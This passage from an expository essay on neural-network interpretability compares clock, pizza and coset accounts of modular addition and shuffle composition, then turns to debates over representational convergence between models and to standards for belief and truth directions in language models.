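The pizza method averages the two points. The midpoint of 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07), at an angle of 15 degrees. Other pairs that add up to 1, such as 0 and 1 or 5 and 8, have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, either at 15 degrees or on the opposite side at 195 degrees. Each of the twelve answers has its own line, and the points closest to that line form two opposite slices of the pizza. The network gets the answer from which pair of slices the midpoint is in. Doubling the midpoint's angle identifies the pair, because twice 15 is 30 and twice 195 is 390, which are both the position of 1 on the circle.

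The clock method has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other. The pizza method needs only sums and absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. A ReLU network can easily compute absolute values, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The methods also give different scores to the possible answers. If a, b and c are the angles of the two inputs and a possible answer, the scores are:

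- clock: cos(a + b − c)
- pizza: |cos((a − b)/2)| × cos(a + b − c), approximately

Both scores are highest when c is the correct answer. But the pizza score for the correct answer is lower when the inputs are far apart on the circle. For 10 and 3, it is 0.26 instead of 1. For 1 and 7, which are opposite each other, the pizza score is 0 for every answer. Their midpoint is the centre of the circle, as is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint doesn't determine whether the answer is 1 + 7 = 8 or 2 + 8 = 10.

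### When does each method appear?

Zhong and colleagues trained networks to add numbers as on a clock with 59 hours instead of 12. They compared two one-layer versions of the transformer, the design used for most language models. A transformer uses attention to combine information from different parts of its input, and attention can multiply values together. One version had ordinary attention, and the other had its attention fixed at a constant value.

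Both versions learned to answer perfectly, but their scores followed different patterns. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time in the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained over 99 per cent of the variation in its scores, while the clock formula explained only about 75 per cent. They also measured how much the correct answer's score depended on the distance between the inputs, from 0 if distance explained all the variation to 1 if it explained none. The result was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention, as we would expect if the first used the pizza formula and the second used the clock formula.

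The pizza network avoided the problem of opposite pairs by using several circles at once, each with the numbers in a different order. Two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle can be much closer on another. The network got 32.8 per cent of the sums right with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three.

The researchers varied the strength of attention between these two extremes and found that networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza method to the clock method. Wider networks switched only at higher attention strengths. Some networks near the boundary may use one method on some circles and the other method on the rest.

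There are also solutions other than clock and pizza. Of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly, only about a third arranged the numbers cleanly in circles. Others arranged them in lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. So a perfect score doesn't show that a network has learned either method.

### Two accounts of how networks combine shuffles

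Modular addition belongs to a larger family of tasks that involve combining two operations into one. Turning a clock forward three hours and then ten has the same effect as turning it forward one hour, and shuffling five cards twice has the same effect as some single shuffle. Mathematicians call a collection of operations like this a group if each operation can also be undone. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and a network can learn to name the single shuffle that results from any two.

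Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks use one method for all such tasks. The network represents each operation as a matrix, or table of numbers, chosen so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined operation. It then outputs the answer whose matrix best fits the product. For the hours on a clock, the matrices are rotations, so this is the same as the clock method.

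A group usually has several suitable sets of matrices, which mathematicians call representations. A simple one for shuffles gives each shuffle a single number, +1 if it takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. Two odd shuffles combine to make an even one, just as −1 × −1 = +1. Knowing the sign of the combined shuffle rules out half of the 120 possible answers. A larger representation, such as one made of four-by-four matrices, can identify the exact shuffle.

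Chughtai and colleagues trained networks of two designs on seven groups and concluded that all of them used this method. But when they trained 50 networks on the five-card task with different seeds, the representations learned varied. Most often a network learned two, usually the +1/−1 representation and a four-by-four one. Some learned more, but none learned the six-by-six one. The researchers found evidence for what they call weak universality, meaning that networks follow the same general principles, and against strong universality, meaning that they learn the same particular features and circuits.

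In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the five-card experiment with the same design but reached a different conclusion. They found no evidence that the networks multiplied any matrices other than the single numbers +1 and −1. Instead, most units helped to check a simple fact about the result, such as whether the card that starts in position 5 ends in position 1.

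An idealised unit of this kind adds two numbers, one for each shuffle:

| Position | If the first shuffle moves the card there | If the second shuffle moves the card there to position 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | 4 | −4 |

If the first shuffle moves the card from position 5 to position 2, and the second moves whatever is in position 2 to position 1, the unit adds −2 and 2 and gets 0. Any other total means the card ends up somewhere else. ReLU also turns negative totals into 0, so the network needs another unit with all the signs reversed to detect those cases. With 25 such checks, one for each combination of five starting and five final positions, the network can work out the whole shuffle. All the shuffles that take the card from position 5 to position 1 form what mathematicians call a coset, so Stander and colleagues call this a coset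 circuit. Other units used other cosets.

In 228 networks trained on five or six cards, over 99 per cent of the units responded to membership in cosets, and most responded to almost nothing else. The researchers tested this explanation by changing the networks. Reversing the signs of one shuffle's contributions reduced accuracy on five cards from almost 100 per cent to 0, but reversing the signs for both shuffles left it at 100 per cent, as we would expect if the two contributions have to cancel out. When the researchers replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which lets a single unit detect both positive and negative totals, the networks' average error fell from about two millionths to less than a trillionth.

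The last result is the most persuasive, because the coset account predicts it and the matrix account gives no reason to expect it. Chughtai and colleagues had found that a network failed when they removed the parts it needed according to the matrix account. But Stander and colleagues found that the same parts mattered on the coset account. Removing a part can therefore show that the network needs it without showing what the part does.

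Stander and colleagues also explain why the evidence for matrices looked so good. The networks' scores for possible answers closely followed the matrix formula. If the networks use cosets, a score depends on how many cosets the possible answer shares with the correct one, and Stander and colleagues prove that this number also correlates with the matrix formula.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) describe another circuit in these networks, the ρ-set circuit. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) revisits whether networks discover a group's basic representations. But finding these representations in a network's weights wouldn't be enough to show that it multiplies matrices, because units that respond to cosets produce the same kind of pattern.

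Both teams studied networks with the same design and task. If each team had studied a different network, we might have taken their differing accounts as evidence that the two networks worked differently, even though the difference would have been at least partly in the explanations.

### Are clock and pizza the same algorithm?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clock, pizza and coset circuits are versions of a single algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us find a number from its remainders. To add 10 and 3 on a 12-hour clock this way:

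1. Divide by 3. The remainders are 1 and 0, which add up to 1, so the answer is 1, 4, 7 or 10.
2. Divide by 4. The remainders are 2 and 3, which add up to 5, or 1 after removing another 4. So the answer is 1, 5 or 9.
3. Only 1 is on both lists.

This doesn't work for 59 because it is prime. But McCracken and colleagues found that units do something similar with circles. Each unit is active for a set of answers that are close together on its circle. The numbers are in a different order on each circle, so units on different circles pick out different sets, and with enough circles only the correct answer fits them all. The researchers call these sets approximate cosets.

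The researchers tested this on networks with one to four layers. When they replaced the units' activity with simple wave formulas, the networks still answered every sum correctly across a wide range of training settings. Transformers with several layers needed a more complicated formula after the first layer. As the theory predicted, the number of circles grew slowly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the clock's size.

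But McCracken and colleagues claim only that the networks share an abstract algorithm. They compare it to breadth-first search, which explores a network by visiting the nearest places first and can be programmed in different ways. McCracken and colleagues accept that clock and pizza circuits could likewise compute the same features very differently, which is compatible with what Zhong and colleagues found. The extension to other groups is still a conjecture, because McCracken and colleagues tested only modular addition and relied on Stander and colleagues for the shuffles.

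Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the clock circuit is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally. They took a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and examined the totals that reach the first hidden layer after attention. If the clock network had already added the angles, all input pairs with the same sum would have been at one point on the edge of a circle. Instead, both networks spread the pairs over a filled disc, as the pizza method does when it averages two points. Units in both networks also responded most strongly when the inputs were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of the pizza method.

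This is good evidence that the two networks are more alike than their names suggest. But a matching disc at one stage doesn't show that every later step matches. Zhong and colleagues found that one network's scores depended strongly on the distance between the inputs, while the other's depended on it much less. That is a real difference in how the networks reach their answers, whether or not we call the second network a clock. The same two researchers led both papers that argue for a single algorithm, so it would be useful for another team to repeat the analysis.

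The researchers therefore disagree mostly about how to group the methods. They largely agree that networks that learn this task use waves or circles. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (October 2026) takes this as established and asks why training leads to circles.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how the seed affects the result in a simple two-layer network. Each unit's random starting weights contain a mixture of waves, one for each possible circle. The wave that starts out strongest and best aligned with the unit's outgoing weights grows fastest, until it is the only one left. The seed therefore determines which circle each unit uses. But in a network with 512 units and a clock of 23 numbers, the units together used all 11 possible circles. Two such networks could therefore have the same set of circles even if no unit in one matched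 the unit in the same position in the other. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with more layers, or with a trainable first step that turns each number into a vector, used far fewer of the possible circles, so two of these networks could more easily differ in which circles they use.

Computer scientists have the same difficulty with ordinary programs. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* describes two extremes, one where every program is a different algorithm and one where all programs with the same outputs are the same algorithm. Most people want something in between, since quicksort and mergesort both sort a list but count as different algorithms. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) gives the example of Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. One version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger, and another divides and keeps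 the remainder. With 17 and 5, the first version subtracts 5 three times to get 2, and the second divides once and gets a remainder of 2. We usually call both Euclid's algorithm, but it is debatable whether they are the same algorithm.

The answer depends on why we are asking. If we want to predict which sums a damaged network is likely to get wrong, we should treat clock and pizza as different, because only the pizza method has trouble with opposite pairs. We can treat them as the same when explaining why both networks use several circles. Functionalists face a similar choice about co-believers, and Block's objections about liberalism and chauvinism show how hard that choice is.

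### The same picture from different parts

Differences in how networks are organised sometimes matter more than the output they share. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) compares networks that draw the same image but are organised differently inside. It proposes that ordinary training tends to produce representations that are both fractured, meaning that the network splits up information that belongs together, and entangled, meaning that parts that should be independent affect one another.

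Suppose two networks draw the same face. In one, a single weight controls the size of both eyes. In the other, separate parts draw the left and right eyes, and changing the part for the left eye also bends the mouth. The finished pictures look the same, but we can tell the networks apart by trying to make the eyes bigger.

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general problem that representations can be equivalent in everything we observe and still respond differently when we intervene. The same-or-different networks were a small example, since they gave the same answers until we set one of their units to zero.

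The idea that ordinary training usually produces fractured and entangled representations is still a hypothesis. The modular addition networks are a partial counterexample, because they learned regular, circular representations through ordinary training. Training may be less likely to produce well-organised representations in a network that only has to draw one picture than in one that has to solve sums outside its training data.

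### One network with several explanations

So far we have assumed that each network has one correct explanation, and that we only have to decide how detailed it should be. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. The networks computed simple logical functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is true. Méloux and colleagues found more than one acceptable explanation in every case, in four ways:

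- Different circuits within one network could each reproduce its behaviour.
- A single circuit could have several interpretations.
- Several algorithms could match the network's causes and effects.
- A single algorithm could match different parts of the network's activation space.

One circuit can have two interpretations. For example, a hidden unit's activation might be high only when two earlier hidden units are both high. If high means "true", the unit computes "and". If high means "false", it computes "or", because its output is false only when both of its inputs are false. The experimenter decides what the network's inputs and outputs stand for, but nobody has decided what "high" means for the hidden units.

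We could treat this as two ways of saying the same thing, like the two orders of a pair of swapped units. Several circuits are harder to dismiss that way, because they are different parts of the network. But a network can use more than one circuit. The pizza network used several circles at once, and a full explanation would include all of them. Before we conclude that there is no fact about which explanation is right, we should check whether the network uses both circuits, or whether one of them reproduces the behaviour only when we isolate it.

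A more serious problem is that several algorithms can match one network. Researchers test for a match using causal abstraction. They pair each step of the algorithm with part of the network's activations, change that part, and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. This test is stricter than comparing outputs, and it is close to what functionalists mean by sharing an organisation. But the result depends on which pairings are allowed. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can match any algorithm perfectly if the pairing can be arbitrarily complicated. A sufficiently complicated pairing can perform the computation itself, as a stitch sometimes does.

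Researchers therefore usually allow only linear pairings, which look for each step along fixed directions. This restriction makes the test meaningful but relies on the linear representation hypothesis. Even then, a match may not be unique.

When several explanations can fit the same network, it is harder to compare two networks. Suppose that explanations P and Q both fit one network, and Q and R both fit another. An investigator who finds P in the first and R in the second will report that the networks work differently, while one who finds Q in both will report that they work in the same way. To avoid this, investigators would have to look for all the explanations that fit each network, which Méloux and colleagues could do only because their networks were tiny.

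If several mechanisms can fit the same network equally well, even when we are free to intervene on every unit, looking inside may not always tell us which interpretation is right. This matters for Dennett's opponents, who could hope to use the mechanism inside a person's head to choose between two interpretations that predict the person's behaviour equally well.

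## Do models with different designs and data arrive at the same geometry?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that networks with different designs, tasks and kinds of data are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", and that the convergence becomes stronger as models grow. This includes networks trained only on photographs and networks trained only on text, which have a less obvious reason to resemble each other than networks that learn the same sums. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things, as these networks see only photographs or sentences.

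Huh and colleagues use "convergence" to mean that models arrange the same items in increasingly similar patterns of distances. Churchland thought two people's activation spaces had to be alike in much the same way for the people to share concepts.

### Do pictures and captions have the same neighbours?

Huh and colleagues gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. They then calculated what fraction of each item's ten nearest neighbours the two models had in common. Better language models shared more neighbours with the vision models, but the scores rose only to 0.16 out of 1.

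A score of 0.16 means that, on average, 1.6 of the ten neighbours were the same. In a sample of 1,024 pairs, two unrelated models would share about 0.1 neighbours on average. The overlap is therefore about sixteen times what we would expect by chance, but more than eight of the ten neighbours still differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this mismatch is mostly noise or a sign of major differences.

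Among 78 vision models, those that did well on many tasks had similar representations, while the representations of weaker models varied.

Huh and colleagues chose neighbour overlap after CKA showed only a very weak trend. They argue that CKA is too strict, because it may not matter exactly how far apart a model places an orange and Bill Gates. That is reasonable, but it means the evidence for convergence depended on a particular measure from the start.

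Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why models might arrive at the same geometry. The first is that models now have to do many tasks, and each task rules out some representations. A network that separates cats from cars can ignore colour unless it must also sort things by colour. The second is size. If there is a best representation, two small models may miss it in different ways, while two large ones can both get close. The third is a bias towards simple solutions. A large network could fit its data in many ways, but training seems to favour simple ones, and Huh and colleagues suppose that this bias grows with size.

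The observed trend fits all three causes, so we can't tell from it which of them matter. The argument also applies only to general-purpose models. Huh and colleagues accept that a system for predicting protein structures and one for keeping a car in its lane might have little in common.

### Translating between models without a dictionary

If two models arrange texts in the same shape, we should be able to line up their spaces by shape alone, as we could line up two unlabelled maps of the same coast. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a system called vec2vec that does this for text embedding models, which turn each text into a single vector. They gave it a million vectors from each of two models, made from different passages so that there were no matching pairs to learn from.

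For each model, vec2vec has one small network that converts its vectors into a common space and another that converts them back. A shared network between them processes the vectors in the common space. To translate a vector, the system brings it in through one model's converter and sends it out through the other's. Training combines several pressures:

1. Other networks, called discriminators, learn to tell translated vectors from real ones, and the translator learns to fool them.
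2. A vector that goes into the common space and back out to its own model should be unchanged.
3. A vector translated to the other model and back should also return to where it started.
4. Translation should preserve how similar each pair of vectors is.

The first pressure by itself could produce realistic vectors that belong to the wrong texts. When Jha and colleagues removed the fourth pressure, accuracy for one pair of models fell from 91 per cent to zero.

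They measured accuracy by translating the vector for a new passage and checking whether the closest of 8,192 real vectors belonged to the same passage. Accuracy ranged from 82 to 100 per cent across twenty translations between five models. Six of the twenty are weak evidence because both models were built on BERT, and their vectors scored 99 or 100 per cent even without translation. For the other fourteen, untranslated vectors scored zero, so vec2vec had found a real correspondence.

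It did much worse on some other material. On medical records, accuracy for one pair fell to 1 per cent. Accuracy for translations to or from CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions together, ranged from zero to 72 per cent. For the pair tested with fewer vectors from one model, accuracy was 92 per cent with a million, 81 per cent with 50,000 and 1 per cent with 10,000. Training was also unstable, and Jha and colleagues reported the best of several runs.

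The instability seems to come from vec2vec's training method rather than from the models' geometry. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, measured the fraction of candidates that lay closer to a translated vector than the correct match did. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect translation gives 0. Averaged over runs, vec2vec scored 0.41 on text, while two simpler methods scored almost exactly 0.

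Schnaus and colleagues then tried to align pictures with captions, again without any pairs. Their method sorts each model's vectors into 30 clusters and matches the clusters across models to make CKA as high as possible. It then alternates between pairing individual vectors and finding the rotation that best fits those pairs. Across 21 combinations of vision and language models, an average of 15.4% of captions were closer to a picture than its own caption was. For CLIP, which was trained on 400 million picture-caption pairs, the figure was 0.06%.

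The unpaired alignment is therefore far too rough to find a particular caption, but it recovers broad categories. On average, it sorted 47 per cent of small photographs into the correct class out of ten, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. This is the strongest evidence yet that vision and language models share some geometry, because a method given no matched pairs can rely only on what their geometries have in common. Phillip Isola co-wrote both this study and the paper that proposed the original hypothesis, so an independent replication would be useful.

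### What happens when we correct the scores?

None of this shows that models become more alike as they improve. Larger models usually have wider layers and more of them, and both can raise similarity scores by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* corrects for this in 204 pairs of vision and language models. The researchers repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and found a threshold that the shuffled scores exceeded at most 5 per cent of the time. The corrected score is

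(observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or zero if that is negative. If the observed CKA is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, for example, the corrected score is only 0.2. The original study had reported the best match between any two layers, so the researchers also took the best match in each shuffled comparison.

The correction lowered CKA's correlation with the language models' ranking by ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the researchers then found no systematic rise in CKA with model size. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The researchers therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models increasingly match in which items are neighbours but not in the distances between them. They present it as a refinement, since models that matched in all distances would also match in neighbours.

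*From Plato to Aristotle* disputes the part about CKA. It shows that correcting the best match over all layers can itself remove a trend, because the chance level of that match rises as models use more dimensions. In one family of language models, LLaMA-1, the correction changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When the researchers instead compared fixed layers, either middle or final, the corrected trend kept its original direction. Whether overall geometry converges is therefore unsettled.

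Neighbour overlap has its own problem because its meaning depends on the size of the sample. Among 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1 per cent. A picture of a car may have other vehicles as neighbours in both models because nothing closer is available. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million pairs. In a collection that large, the nearest neighbours in a vision model may be cars photographed from the same angle, while those in a language model may be captions that name the same model of car. The overlap of the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, but the overlap of the nearest 1 per cent stayed about the same.

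*From Plato to Aristotle* attributes at least part of this fall to the change of scale, since the ten nearest of 15 million items are much closer together than the ten nearest of 1,024. But pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 at the larger scale. Some of these pairs came from the same family, such as two sizes of OpenLLaMA, so we would expect their geometry to match. Others were less alike, such as DINOv2 and the vision half of CLIP. The geometry of two models of the same kind can therefore match in fine detail, while that of a vision model and a language model mostly doesn't.

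Longer captions didn't solve this. Koepke and colleagues used one of Google's Gemini models to write captions of up to 500 words for a collection of labelled photographs, and agreement between vision and language models stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. Measured by CKA, which gives most weight to the broadest differences, this agreement was 83 to 92 per cent as high as the agreement between two vision models. It was only 51 to 58 per cent as high when the researchers compared the full ranking of distances.

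They also found that the original trend did not hold for newer language models on tests of reasoning and general knowledge. These models scored higher than earlier ones without becoming correspondingly more like DINOv2. The trend partly continued on two easier measures of language ability, which newer models are close to mastering.

Vision and language models still agree broadly, and well above chance, about which kinds of things belong together, and models that handle the same kind of data agree much more closely. The agreement described as "local" in the Aristotelian hypothesis is of the broad kind, because it also concerns the nearest 1 per cent of items. Among the language models in the original study, better ones agree more with vision models at that scale. There is little evidence that vision and language models are converging on a single representation in all its detail.

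### When equal outputs force a match

Mathematics can tell us something about when models have to match. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that, in a large family of models, the outputs determine the final representation up to a linear map. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, set out the conditions. The family includes language models such as GPT-2 and ordinary classifiers. Each model has a vector f(x) for the input and a vector g(y) for every possible output, and it calculates probabilities as

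p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

The dot means that we multiply the two vectors' matching entries and add the results. The sum in the denominator covers all possible outputs.

Suppose two such models use vectors of the same length, M, and give every output exactly the same probability for every input. Their input vectors are then related by an invertible linear map, provided that the differences between output vectors span all M dimensions and the differences between input vectors do too.

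To see why, we can compare the probabilities of two outputs:

log(p(y|x) / p(y₀|x)) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))

Suppose M is 2 and there are three outputs. In the first model, the other two output vectors differ from g(y₀) by (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the second, they differ by (1, 1) and (0, 2). If the first model represents an input as (a, b) and the second represents it as (c, d), they assign the same probabilities only if a = c + d and b = 2d. These equations hold for every input, so they give a linear map from the second model's representation to the first's.

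The theorem covers only the vectors just before the output, so the earlier layers may differ. It also allows the map to stretch the space, which can change every point's nearest neighbour, as it did when we multiplied the colour unit by four. So even models with identical outputs could score badly on Huh and colleagues' test.

A linear match doesn't guarantee the same organisation either. For two of the same-or-different networks, we can calculate each one's hidden activations from the other's with weighted sums and constants when inputs are between −1 and 1. But setting a unit to zero affected the two networks differently.

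Real models never have exactly equal outputs, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that nearly equal outputs do not guarantee similar geometry. For example, two classifiers with nearly equal outputs could each represent a picture by two numbers and space four classes evenly around a circle, one in the order dog, wolf, car, lorry and the other in the order dog, car, wolf, lorry. Dog and car are opposite each other in the first arrangement and adjacent in the second, so no linear map turns one into the other.

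If the output vectors have length 10 and a picture lies exactly in the dog direction at length 1, both models give "dog" a probability of about 99.99 per cent. But the first gives "wolf" a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and the second about 1 in 485 million. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of difference between probabilities, gives such unlikely outputs very little weight. We can bring the divergence as close to zero as we like by making the output vectors longer, without changing how either model arranges the pictures.

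The proof requires more possible outputs than M, and it shows only that such pairs of models exist. But Nielsen and colleagues found substantially different representations in some trained image classifiers that performed about equally well, apparently for a similar reason. On artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations, which fits the idea that size promotes convergence. Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance, based on the logarithms of the probabilities, and prove that models close by that measure must have similar representations.

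Language models may be more tightly constrained than these classifiers. Several words can usually come next in a text, so a good model has to get the ratios between their probabilities roughly right instead of assigning nearly all the probability to one. This is a reason to expect more similarity between language models, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### Does the agreement come from the world or from the data?

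A perfect match between two models would not show that either represents the world accurately, since both could have been trained on the same misleading photographs. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) points out that Roeder and colleagues' result relates two learned representations to each other, not to whatever produced the data.

Huh and colleagues give an idealised argument that models agree because they learn how often things occur together in the world. Suppose rain and umbrellas each appear in 1 per cent of scenes, and both appear in 0.1 per cent. They occur together ten times as often as they would by chance. If a model learns by judging whether two observations came from the same occasion, then under certain conditions the dot product of its vectors for "rain" and "umbrella" will approach the logarithm of ten, plus a constant. If every event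 has exactly one picture and one description, these ratios are the same in pictures and in text, so models trained on either learn the same geometry.

Real pictures and texts don't correspond in this way. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that a photograph can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that words may not capture what it is like to watch a total eclipse. They suggest that models can agree only as far as their data contain the same information.

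Some critics object on philosophical grounds to inferring from models' agreement that they represent reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models align, but argues that a probability distribution over events is not a representation and so cannot be what representations converge on. The rain example partly answers this objection, since a set of vectors that reproduces its ratios is a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a harder objection, the disjunction problem. If dogs activate a state, and so do foxes at dusk, the state might represent "dog" and be wrong about the foxes, or it might represent "dog or fox at dusk" and always be right. Two models could agree on every such case, and their agreement would still not show which of these they represent.

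The main rival explanation is that the models learned from overlapping data. Koepke and colleagues think we should expect broad agreement between vision and language models when both learn from the internet. People choose what to photograph and what to write about, and they often put the photos and text on the same page.

Some evidence suggests that models don't need overlapping data to arrive at the same geometry. Huh and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi, who stitched together two vision models trained on different collections of photographs, one mostly of objects and one of places. But stitching can succeed even when two models' geometries differ, and people chose what to photograph in both collections, so the data may still have been alike in some ways.

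Schnaus and colleagues also aligned pictures from one collection with captions from another. The average score was 0.236 (lower is better), which is worse than the 0.154 for a single collection but much better than guessing. Their method therefore doesn't depend on hidden pairs in the data it aligns. But the models were already trained, so the result doesn't show that their training data were separate.

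Colour is a more direct test. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur near one another in photographs, and compared the result with the arrangements in language models. Both roughly matched the way people perceive colours. The arrangement from photographs used no text, so it can't have come from captions. But the language models were trained on text written by people who see colours, so their arrangements may reflect facts about human vision rather than about light.

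The clearest cases use data from outside the internet, so overlapping web pages can't explain them. Schnaus and colleagues aligned measurements of gene activity in blood cells with measurements of which stretches of DNA are accessible, with an average score of 0.089. They also aligned brain scans from different people, with a score of 0.033. These results show that a common source in the world can produce matching geometry, but not that a common source is why vision and language models agree.

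To separate the two explanations for those models, researchers would have to vary the world and the overlap in data independently. They could train a vision model and a language model on records of the same artificial world that have no scene in common. If the models matched as closely as models trained on the same scenes, the match would not depend on overlapping data. They could then train both models on records in which bananas are always blue. If those models matched equally well, their agreement would not be evidence that bananas are blue anywhere else.

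## Do language models share beliefs, or only features?

Even if two models trained on records in which bananas are always blue arranged fruits and colours in the same geometry, that alone would not show that both believe bananas are blue. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) distinguishes three things to look for in a model: a concept, such as "banana"; a proposition, such as "bananas are blue"; and an attitude to the proposition, such as believing it, wanting it or supposing it for the sake of argument. A model could represent the proposition that banks often refuse loans to a certain group because it believes it, or because its goal is to refuse those loans. SAE features mostly correspond to concepts, so matching them across models does not show whether the models share propositions or attitudes.

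Chalmers also places lasting beliefs in a network's weights and current judgements in its activations. A probe reads only activations, so at best it detects judgements, and we have to infer any lasting beliefs from them.

### Four standards for an inner belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out four standards for counting an inner state of a language model as belief-like:

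- Accuracy: what we read off the state is mostly true, on subjects where we would expect the model to know the facts.
- Coherence: the readings are consistent with one another. If the model counts "Paris is in France" as true, it should count "Paris is not in France" as false, and rephrasing a sentence should make no difference.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading works for cities, numbers, plants and other subjects.
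- Use: the model relies on the state when it works out what to say.

A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, and no single standard is enough. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that were over 80 per cent accurate on a set of common facts, but the set had no sentences with "not". When Levinstein and Herrmann added some, accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. Many other properties correlate with truth in any convenient set of test sentences, such as being easy to check online or being what most Westerners believe.

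We can test whether a model uses an activation as a belief by changing the activation and observing what the model does. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If we push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and it starts recommending a newspaper instead, that is evidence that it was using the activation as a belief.

These standards apply to one model at a time. Two models could both meet them for "dogs have fur" while using different directions in activation space, so a shared belief must play the same role in both models but need not be encoded the same way. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that their standards are stricter than Dennett's definition. They look inside the model because they doubt that its behaviour is rich enough to reveal stable beliefs, since it only produces text and offering it money for an honest forecast is pointless.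 *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes a position closer to Dennett's, that an explicit inner representation may be sufficient for belief but is not necessary.

### Predicting a model's answers from one number

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether behaviour is enough. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, games in which one player is secretly a werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. For each case they asked for 16 different responses, some of them probability estimates and others decisions, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet.

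If a model has a belief about the patient, one number should lie behind all 16 responses. Smolin and Wilder call this number z, the model's degree of belief that the patient has the disease. For decisions with a stated threshold, they assume

logit Pr(act) = α + β(logit z − logit τ)

where τ is the threshold, logit p means log(p/(1 − p)), and α and β describe how the model turns beliefs into actions. Suppose α is 0, β is 3, and the instructions are to order a test if the chance of disease is above one in three. A degree of belief of a half has odds of 1, and the threshold has odds of ½, so the ratio is 2. The formula raises this to the power β, giving odds of 8 to 1 that the model orders the test, or about 89 per cent. If z is 0.2, the chance is only 11 per cent.

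Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the responses correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time and explained 60 to 90 per cent of their variation. Weaker models were much less predictable. The predictions stayed accurate for capable models when they fitted the formula on two of the areas and tested it on the third. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the results.

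The restriction to a simple formula matters because a single number can encode any behaviour if the rule for decoding it is complicated enough. With that restriction, the result is good evidence that capable models behave as if they had beliefs, at least in decisions about a yes-or-no question, and it weakens Herrmann and Levinstein's reason for distrusting behaviour. It also suggests a test for co-believers. If two models' responses about a patient both fit a z of 0.7, the models share a degree of belief in Dennett's sense, whatever happens inside them. But these beliefs are about a case the prompt has just described, and they can change while a model reasons about it, so two copies of one model may stop being co-believers partway through a conversation.

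### Is there a direction for truth?

Researchers who look inside a language model usually search for a truth direction, along which the model's activations for true statements separate from those for false ones. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported such directions in 2023. They also tested whether the model uses these directions by changing its activations along them and checking whether it then classified a statement differently.

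Surface wording can't explain the success of Marks and Tegmark's truth probes. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested this by training a classifier on the words alone, using statements about cities with and without "not". The classifier scored 0.50 on negated statements about Spanish words, no better than guessing, while the published probes had scored 0.96 and 0.99 on the same test.

Negation still causes trouble. Marks and Tegmark themselves found cases in which the truth direction for plain statements about cities differed from the one for negated statements. In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained this by separating a general truth direction from a second direction whose sign flips when a statement contains "not". Here is a made-up example, with the general direction first:

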